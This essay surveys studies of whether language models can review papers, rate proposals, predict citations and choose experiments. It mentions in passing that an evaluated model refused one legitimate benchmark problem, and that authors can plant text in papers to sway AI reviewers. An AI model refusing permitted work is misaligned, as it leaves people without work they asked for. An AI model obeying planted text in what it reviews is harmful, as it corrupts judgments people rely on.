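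Kim and colleagues found that models' criticisms were more significant on average than those of the best human reviewer, which seems to contradict the complaints about nitpicking. The study's limit of five criticisms is a likely reason for the difference, because a model that has to pick five points will leave out most of the trivial ones. The AAAI system's instructions asked for a detailed list of weaknesses. Recognising that a missing control experiment is a serious flaw also differs from recognising that a sound paper isn't worth publishing. The second requires a verdict, which neither set of AI reviews had to give.

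### Giving a verdict

The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, includes an automated reviewer. A model writes five reviews of a paper, then takes the role of a senior reviewer and makes the final decision. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR. For the human baseline, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers.

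Sakana AI, the company behind the system, announced that the automated reviewer "matches human performance". The claim rests partly on balanced accuracy, the average of how often a reviewer accepts papers the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers the conference rejected. Guessing scores 50%. On papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, the automated reviewer scored 66%, the same as the human committees.

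| Reviewer | Rejected papers that it accepts | Accepted papers that it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The human committee and the automated reviewer have equal scores but make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. If the automated reviewer's error rates stayed the same at a conference that accepts 26% of submissions, it would accept 0.26 × 0.83 + 0.74 × 0.52, or about 60% of them. A stricter threshold would make it less lenient, but it would then reject more of the papers that the conference accepted.

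Lu and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the automated reviewer (0.67) than for the human committee (0.49). F1 combines the share of acceptable papers that a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right, so it tends to rise when a test contains more acceptable papers. About 44% of the ICLR papers in the test had been accepted, compared with about 26% of submissions to NeurIPS 2021. With the same error rates and 26% acceptable papers, the automated reviewer's F1 would be about 0.50, almost the same as the committee's.

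*Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* describes Stanford's agentic reviewer, which gives scores instead of decisions. The system searches for related work and rates a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and soundness. Jiang and Ng used 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 to fit a formula that predicts the human score from the seven ratings, then tested it on 147 others. The AI score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers' scores. Jiang and Ng conclude that their system is approaching human-level performance.

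### What it means to match human agreement

A correlation of 0.41 between reviewers is low. To see what it means to match it, suppose, as Cortes and Lawrence did, that each score combines a part that all reviewers share with personal opinion. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41, the shared part accounts for 41% of the variation in scores. The correlations are then roughly:

one reviewer with the shared part = √0.41 = 0.64

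AI score with the shared part = 0.42 / 0.64 = 0.66

average of three reviewers with the shared part = √(3 × 0.41 / (1 + 2 × 0.41)) = 0.82

The AI score tracks the shared opinion about as well as one reviewer does, but less well than the average of three. Conferences usually assign several reviewers to each paper because a single reviewer is so unreliable. The test also included only 147 papers, so chance alone could move the AI's correlation by more than 0.1 in either direction.

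The same calculation shows that even a perfect judge of the part of their scores that reviewers share would correlate with a single reviewer at only 0.64. A model's agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges, whether that agreement is low or matches the agreement between humans.

The shared part can also include tastes that have little to do with quality, and a model trained to predict reviewers' scores would learn those too. Some of the "human" scores may also come from models. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, which found that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written, against the conference's rules. If reviewers at earlier conferences also used models to choose their scores, some of the measured agreement with people is actually agreement with other models.

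### Polish and manipulation

Lu and colleagues checked their automated reviewer on papers by people, then used it to grade papers that The AI Scientist had written. The grades rose steadily with newer models, and Lu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in research quality. But newer models also write more fluently. If the reviewer gives higher grades to good prose, or to text by models like itself, grades could rise without any improvement in the science, and a check on human papers can't rule this out.

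Evidence from human reviewers on the AI-written papers is limited. The team picked three to submit to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of papers. One got scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers themselves judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

Some respondents at AAAI worried that authors would start writing for the AI reviewer instead of improving their science. Authors can also plant text in a paper to sway any model that reads it.

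Polished writing can fool human reviewers too. In the Stanford studies of research ideas, reviewers overrated AI-written plans that looked more complete than they were, and Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing made reviewers more confident. So it would be unfair to reject AI reviewers just because polish can fool them. But a trick that fools a widely used model does more damage, because it works on every paper the model reviews. An author who charms one human reviewer still has to convince two or three others with different tastes.

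### When reviewers get feedback from a model

Models can also advise reviewers, and this use has been tested most rigorously. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned papers to three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could post private suggestions. It flagged rude remarks and vague comments that needed more detail, and pointed to passages that might answer the reviewer's questions. It did not suggest new criticisms of the paper, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

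The trial covered 44,831 reviews, of which 18,946 received feedback. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the system sent no feedback on reviews it rated as already good enough. Among all reviewers selected for feedback, whether or not they received it, at least 22.4% revised their reviews, which is still 13 percentage points more than in the control group.

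The revisions were mostly small. Selection for feedback lengthened reviews by about 14 words on average, and reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added about 80. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and they preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. Those cases came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they don't represent all the reviews that received feedback. In the later discussion, the feedback group had 6% longer responses from authors and 5.5% longer replies from reviewers.

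Feedback had no detectable effect on which papers the conference accepted. It accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to make reviews clearer, and nobody checked whether the reviewers' judgments became more accurate.

The AAAI reviews, which did criticise the papers, also seem to have changed few minds. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered the question said the AI review had altered their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Yet 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Many of those concerns may have been valid but too minor to affect the decision, or the committee members may have given too little weight to a review they knew came from a model.

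## Can models pick the proposals and directions worth pursuing?

Models trained on past decisions can predict fairly well which ideas reached leading journals and which papers received more citations. Without such training, most models approve more than half of the flawed proposals they are shown, and the proposals they write rarely resemble what researchers go on to do. They have done little better than chance at predicting whether a particular scientific advance would happen.

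Someone choosing between proposals has only the plans to judge, and nobody can directly measure a plan's worth. Tests of this judgment therefore score models against a substitute, such as the standing of the journal that published the idea, reviewers' scores, citations, or what the field did next. A model can do well by learning what predicts the substitute, which may not be what makes research valuable.

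### Journal standing

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether a model can read a short description of a research idea and identify the prestige of the journal that published it. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They then reduced articles published after June 2025 to pitches containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or names. The task is to pick the right tier for each pitch, so random guessing scores 25%.

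Management was the only field with human judges: 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. The fine-tuned models were trained on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| General models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
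| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The editors' majority vote excludes 31 pitches that tied, and only about three editors rated each pitch. But more voters would probably not have closed the gap. The junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote was still right only 40.8% of the time.

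Part of the general models' trouble was in using the four-tier scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. The models did much better when Gong and colleagues showed them two pitches and asked them to pick the better one. GPT-5.2 was right on 78.7% of these pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77.3%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from 76.0% to 84.3%, a far smaller gain than on the four-tier test. General models therefore seem fairly good at telling which ideas leading journals prefer, but poor at placing the boundaries between tiers.

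The editors may have had the same difficulty. They agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance, but their agreement was moderate (an alpha of 0.31) on a measure that counts neighbouring tiers as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. They might also have done much better on pairs.

### Merit or the habits of journals?

Which journal publishes a paper depends on the idea, but also on how well the study was done, what it found and whether its subject suits the journal. Of these other factors, the pitch includes only the subject. A model could therefore score well without judging the ideas, by learning which subjects and phrases go with which tier. For example, if a lower-tier journal published mostly studies of hotel staff, a model trained on its articles would learn to mark down any pitch about hotels, which would raise the model's score.

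Gong and colleagues argue that if such surface cues were enough, the untrained models would have done better, since their pretraining data probably includes plenty about journal prestige. This isn't convincing because, even if an untrained model has learned that one journal is more prestigious than another, it has been given no examples that link subjects and phrasing to these particular tiers.

Their other tests are more informative. When they cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model must have depended heavily on the wording or detail of the full pitches, while what the larger model had learned still mostly worked without them.

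Little of it carried over to other fields, though. GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, where models trained on the field itself averaged between 58% and 65%. It should have done better if it had mainly learned to recognise a clear question or a strong argument, even though fields may have good reasons to value different things. Another model scored 46.7% on the new pitches when trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020, and 58.3% when trained on recent articles. The version trained on the older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals having become more selective.

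On 77.5% of the 89 pitches with a clear majority vote, the right answer came from the editors, a pair of fine-tuned models working together, or both. The editors were right on 37 of the 89, so the models must have been right on about 32 of the 52 that the editors got wrong. That is 62%, almost the same as the pair's accuracy on the whole test (60.8%), so the pitches the editors misjudged were no harder for the models. If both had been judging merit, they should have tended to be right on the same pitches. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the models relied on something the editors didn't use.

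These results fit a model that predicts gatekeepers' decisions better than they fit one that judges merit. Such a model would be useful to an author deciding where to submit, and perhaps to an editor with too many submissions. The most confident tenth of its predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues propose using it to sort submissions, with people reviewing the uncertain ones. They also warn that it may inherit journals' bias towards incremental work over novel work. Relying on high-confidence predictions doesn't remove this bias, because a model can predict with high confidence that an idea will do badly with journals even when the idea deserves a chance.

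### Soundness

Whether an experiment can test its hypothesis depends less on a field's tastes, because a plan that leaves out a necessary comparison is flawed wherever it is published. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such flaws before anyone runs the experiments.

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit, and the researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They counted an average soundness score of 2 or less as low and 3 or more as high, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results, and the researchers checked the extracted claims against the original. This gave 458 proposals with low soundness and 641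 with high soundness.

With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the low-soundness proposals and 36.2% of the high-soundness ones. The strict prompt did not make the models better at telling the two groups apart. Their balanced accuracy was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, while guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 had the best balanced accuracy with the ordinary prompt, 70%, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals as unsound.

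The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, so they may have given low soundness scores to good plans that turned out badly. As a check, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. The models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals in this group, whether the researchers or the ICLR reviewers decided which ones were unsound.

The researchers' judgments also make a rough human baseline, although Ho and colleagues caution that they don't show the best people could do. The published scores imply that the researchers agreed with the ICLR reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals. The comparison below uses the ICLR scores as the reference answer for both the researchers and the models.

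| Judge, on the same 327 proposals | Low-soundness proposals rejected | High-soundness proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, one per proposal | 92% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 96% |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 35% | 84% |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 84% | 27% |

The researchers had a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 69% for the best model, Sonnet 4.6. This lead is modest, and some researchers may have recognised papers they had read. But the researchers were much better than most of the models at rejecting unsound proposals, while still approving more than half of the sound ones. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

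The models do catch obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The flaws it missed in the real proposals were subtler.

Giving models access to earlier papers helped only a little. Ho and colleagues tested a system that searches the literature before rating a proposal. At its most balanced setting, it still approved 65.7% of the low-soundness proposals it rated.

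### Real grant applications

Grant reviewers judge both whether a project would matter and whether its plan is sound. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with reviewers' scores on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The applications were confidential, so the models had to run inside a closed computing environment, which ruled out the leading commercial models.

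The best model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Thelwall and colleagues had it score each application ten times, with slightly different prompts, and averaged the results. These averages correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24. So even with ten scores averaged, the model was slightly worse than a reviewer at predicting another reviewer's score. It had less information than the reviewers, because it received only two sections of each application. The other sections covered matters such as the team's ability and the costs.

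The model did worse against the members of the funding panels, who score the shortlisted applications. Its scores correlated at 0.14 with theirs, while panel members' scores correlated at 0.38 with one another. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members interpret the scale more consistently. Panel members also read the same reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which likely explains some of their agreement.

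Thelwall and colleagues suggest that such scores could help identify the weakest applications for quick rejection. The model's average score correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average, which is low for that purpose. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, about a third of the applications in the model's bottom tenth would be in the reviewers' top half. The funder La Caixa already uses language models to flag applications that are unlikely to succeed, but people check those applications before the rejection is final.

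### Citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having significantly more citations. In training, a model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It gets a reward if its pick has more citations.

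The best trained model, which has 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper whichever order the two appeared in. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training, and a difference of one point could easily be luck with 1,000 pairs. The training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading general one. General models did well when they only had to choose between two options, as they did on the journal test.

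Two differences may explain how accuracy could exceed 80% when Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation between review scores and later citations among accepted papers. Tong and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in citations, whereas the accepted papers had all met the same standard. The models were also asked directly which paper had more citations, while the reviewers had scored quality. Choosing between two similar projects is much harder than judging most of these pairs.

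The model might have done well by guessing which papers came from famous laboratories or covered popular topics. Tong and colleagues tested this on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and on another 245 pairs with closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these sets. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were later than any in its training pairs, and 88.5% at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review scores. Training on computer science alone also produced smaller gains in mathematics and physics.

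These controls make it unlikely that the improvement comes mainly from reputation or broad topic, but citation counts still favor papers that other researchers can use. A popular algorithm usually gets far more citations than a careful study showing that something doesn't work. In one example, the model preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field. That is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but it doesn't show which project was the better use of a researcher's time.

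The model also reads abstracts, which usually summarise the findings. A researcher deciding whether to start a project doesn't have that information.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the trained judge to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas. Three other language models, deciding by vote, preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the judge hadn't been trained on citations, so most of the gain didn't depend on citation data. Nobody has carried out any of the ideas. Lin and colleagues found that a model trained against a fixed predictor learned to propose what the predictor overrated, and the same could have happened here.

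### What the field does next

Another way to judge a model's proposals is to see whether researchers choose similar projects. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison in four areas of AI research, including code generation and methods for running models efficiently. A language model summarised each proposal and each 2026 paper under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then checked which headings matched, and rarer kinds of match counted for more. As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another.

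Models reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on citing the same literature. But the human level for ideas is itself low, so a low match rate isn't in itself a sign of poor taste. In machine-learning systems, the 2026 papers matched one another at a rate of only 13.6%. Llama 4 Scout's proposals, when it could choose its topic, matched those papers at a rate of 4.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matched them at 0.9%.

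The human researchers also had an advantage, since a paper from July 2026 could respond to one from February, while the models had only the literature up to the end of 2025. Most of the comparisons used 300 proposals. When Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were human papers, the match improved only slightly, so the number of proposals doesn't explain the gap.

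The models were much more likely to pick the same problem as a human paper than the same solution. For example, some language models are divided into sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory slows the model down. A 2026 paper addressed this by training the model to favour experts it had used recently. One AI proposal instead left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need, so they could be fetched in advance. A second proposal from the same AI model used the paper's approach. The first proposal counts as a miss on approach, but the comparison doesn't show that it would have worked less well.

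Zhong and colleagues examined that objection using the blinded expert review. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026, and each document received two reviews. Half of the documents were in matched pairs of a proposal and a paper, and the other half had no counterpart.

| Average score (0–100) | Papers with a match | AI proposals with a match | Papers without a match | AI proposals without a match |
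|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The scores for expected success support this, but the overall scores barely do, since matched and unmatched proposals differ by only about one point. The blinding was also imperfect, as reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers. They may have marked down work they suspected a model had written. Even if the average unmatched proposal is weak, some may still be good. The review gives little reason to expect many good ones, but it relies on experts' predictions of what will succeed, and the Stanford studies of research ideas suggest that experts predict this poorly.

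Comparing the models raises more doubt about matching as a measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' average of 49.5. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ratings are uncertain, but if matching were a good measure of taste, the model with the most matches should not have been rated lowest.

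One possible explanation is that vague proposals match more easily. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* gives this some support. In that study, models read a community's past papers and made up to five forecasts of what it would work on next, in 624 cases across 52 topics. Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, according to an assessment made without knowledge of the outcomes. The study couldn't determine how much of the lead came from breadth. A forecast such as "researchers will make AI agents more reliable" is almost certain to come true but wouldn't help anyone choose a project.

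### Whether and when an advance will happen

Someone choosing a direction also needs to know whether it is likely to work, and how soon. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. The questions cover whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it, and when it will appear. For the yes-or-no questions, they also altered real claims to create false ones.

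The human comparison covered 100 advances in AI. Participants and GPT-4o received the same evidence, from before the model's training cutoff. On yes-or-no questions, participants scored 73.0% and GPT-4o scored 52.5%. On questions about the approach, participants scored 67.0% and GPT-4o scored 40.0%.

The gap is too large to be luck, but the comparison probably favours the participants, because they answered after many of the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but someone who follows AI may know which way the field went without recognising the particular paper. GPT-4o had no such advantage, because its training data end in October 2023.

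GPT-4o was also an old model by the time of the study, and newer models have improved on only part of the task. On the full set of questions, across all fields, GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for GPT-4o. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.6%, no real improvement on GPT-4o's 51.9%. All three scored below the 57.0% they would have got by always answering "no". These figures aren't directly comparable with the participants' scores, because the participants answered only questions about AI and had evidence in front of them. The study therefore shows that people beat GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether they would beat newer models, especially at choosing the approach.

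The yes-or-no questions may also make models look worse at forecasting than they are. One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because such a new and narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sound for predicting the future, since most findings that anyone could describe so precisely never appear on schedule, but it failed here because Wu and colleagues had started from findings that did appear. A researcher comparing three possible projects faces a different question, which a model might be better at answering.

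Wu and colleagues asked models to propose their own way of achieving an advance, and got a result similar to that of Zhong and colleagues. The proposals' specificity, which a language model scored on a ten-point scale, rose from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4, while their similarity to the method researchers actually used rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Here too, a proposal that differed from the researchers' method might still have worked.

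All six models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. GPT-5.4's predictions were late by 9.5 months on average, and GPT-4o's by almost 36. In a separate set of questions about events that had not yet happened, Wu and colleagues asked the models when an AI system would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May 2026, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

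Wu and colleagues also report that always giving the average date of the advances would have beaten every model, but that rule depends on hindsight. The advances used to test GPT-5.4 all fell within about seven months of the end of its training data, so their average date could not be far from any of them. The model could not have known that the questions stopped there. The tendency to forecast too late is more worrying, because a laboratory that trusted such forecasts might put off work that was about to become possible.

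## Can models choose the next experiment as well as a researcher?

On problems with a clear score, the best model now seems to choose experiments slightly better than strong human researchers, reaching the same results with less computer time. Models do much worse when nobody has decided what counts as progress. When AI agents worked on two open research questions, they completed all the engineering but dropped promising ideas too early, and specialists in each question rejected the agents' papers.

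Choosing the next experiment differs from picking the best idea on a list because each choice depends on what the earlier experiments showed. A researcher who misreads one result may waste the next three experiments, but she can recover from a bad choice if the result shows it was bad. A test of this skill has to follow a project over many steps or start partway through one.

### Eight problems with a score

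TasteVal is the most direct comparison with human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same eight problems in AI development, including choosing training data, training a language model from scratch, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The eight problems are private, but the paper describes a similar one that is not part of the test. The participant picks 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion tokens in nine languages. The score measures how well the trained model predicts new text, with every language weighted equally. The pool is raw web text, full of spam and cookie notices, with 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to appear four or five times. The participant must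 decide whether that much repetition is worthwhile, how to filter out the junk, and which of these questions to test first.

Claude Opus 4.8 runs every participant's experiments as a separate coding agent, and it isn't told whether the participant is a person or a model. One monitor sends back participants' experiment descriptions if they leave research decisions to the agent, and another blocks the agent's reports if they offer advice. Participants run one experiment at a time within their 40 hours of processor time. They see their scores on a validation set, but the final result comes from a separate test set they never see.

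Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt. Each of the 20 models in the main comparison made six attempts per problem.

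### Hours saved and points gained

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours of processor time to reach her final score, and a model reaches that score after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours and the model took 40 to reach it, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

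Jaffe and Sherburn also compare final scores, ignoring how long each side took to reach them. On this scale, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
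| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose interval lies entirely above the expert baseline. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. It is also calculated with the human attempts held fixed, so it leaves out how differently the same people might have done on a second try. The 2.30 is the highest of 20 scores, so it is probably also partly due to luck. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed its multiplier.

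Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with the experts indirectly to get the 2.30, because a multiplier measured directly against the experts doesn't reflect how far a model goes beyond the expert's best score. They measured these models against Claude Opus 5, then converted the results into expert units using models they could compare with both Opus 5 and the experts. This adds some uncertainty, but their estimate of how fast the multiplier is growing changed little when they compared every model directly with the experts.

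The multiplier has grown much faster than the final scores. It doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the multiplier rose almost elevenfold while the final score tripled.

The two measures diverge on the same runs because progress slows late in a run, when a small lead in score equals many hours of work. Fewer than half of Fable 5.1's runs improved their result after the 30th hour. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to her final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 5%. A model that scores about 5% better at every point will reach her final score in half the time, a multiplier of 2.

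A laboratory short of processor time would care about the hours saved, while one that wants the best possible result would care more about the final score. Opus 5.5 leads the experts by 14% on that score, though the lead could be as small as 1%. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt, so a laboratory could afford several and keep the one with the best validation score.

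Having a separate coder doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 wrote and ran its own code, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as its 0.84 with the coder. People may have found the arrangement more awkward. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per run in the best human attempts and 0.5 in Opus 5.5's, usually because the human descriptions left out details. Rejections used no processor time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so they probably explain little of the gap.

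### How the experts and the models worked

The best human attempts averaged about 49 experiments, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. People usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1, the model whose habits the paper describes in most detail, often bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

The experts were also better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. This probably had little effect on its scores, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with low-noise scoring. On a noisier problem, a researcher who treats every small gain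 as real could spend weeks building on results that were due to chance.

Models may develop more careful habits if they think for longer. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep working after starting an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference to efficiency.

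A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to spend hours running it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the human and AI runs. The models saw a description of each experiment and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores. To make errors comparable across problems, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next in that run. Always predicting the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, and always predicting the best score so far gave 0.56. Because scores vary randomly, even the best possible forecasts would have an average error of at least 0.21.

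The newest models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and the floor. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. No people made these forecasts, so we can't use them to tell whether the experts chose experiments well because they predicted results well.

None of the models invented a method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four groups: tuned versions of a known recipe, new combinations of known parts, submissions with a substantially modified part, and submissions with a part that didn't exist before. No submissions fell into the last group, and neither did any of the roughly 1,600 additional experiments they checked from the most successful runs.

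But none of the human submissions were inventions either. About 20% were tuned, 72% were combinations and 8% had a modified part. The lack of inventions among the models' submissions is therefore no evidence that people were more original on these problems. It does mean the models caught up with the experts on work that didn't require new methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains do require them.

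### Next steps in real investigations

The TasteVal problems were chosen to have quick, reliable scores, and Jaffe and Sherburn say this may make models look better than they would in frontier research. Most investigations lack such a score. For example, a researcher trying to find out why a training run keeps crashing has no number to measure her progress by.

Anthropic tested models on investigations of this kind using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Anthropic gave each model only the work up to that moment and asked it to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, with access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model in November 2025, Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and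 Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic points out that a 64% win rate doesn't mean the model chooses better than its researchers. The researcher's choice had gone badly at every moment in the set, so a suggestion could win by being merely reasonable. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

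A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mix. Suppose that research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and that the 20% figure applied to Mythos Preview. If w is the share of moments where the researcher chooses badly, the model would win half of all comparisons when

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.50

which gives w = 0.68. The researcher would have to choose badly about two thirds of the time before the model drew level. Most real decisions probably fall somewhere between the two sets, and nobody has tested the models on a random sample of them.

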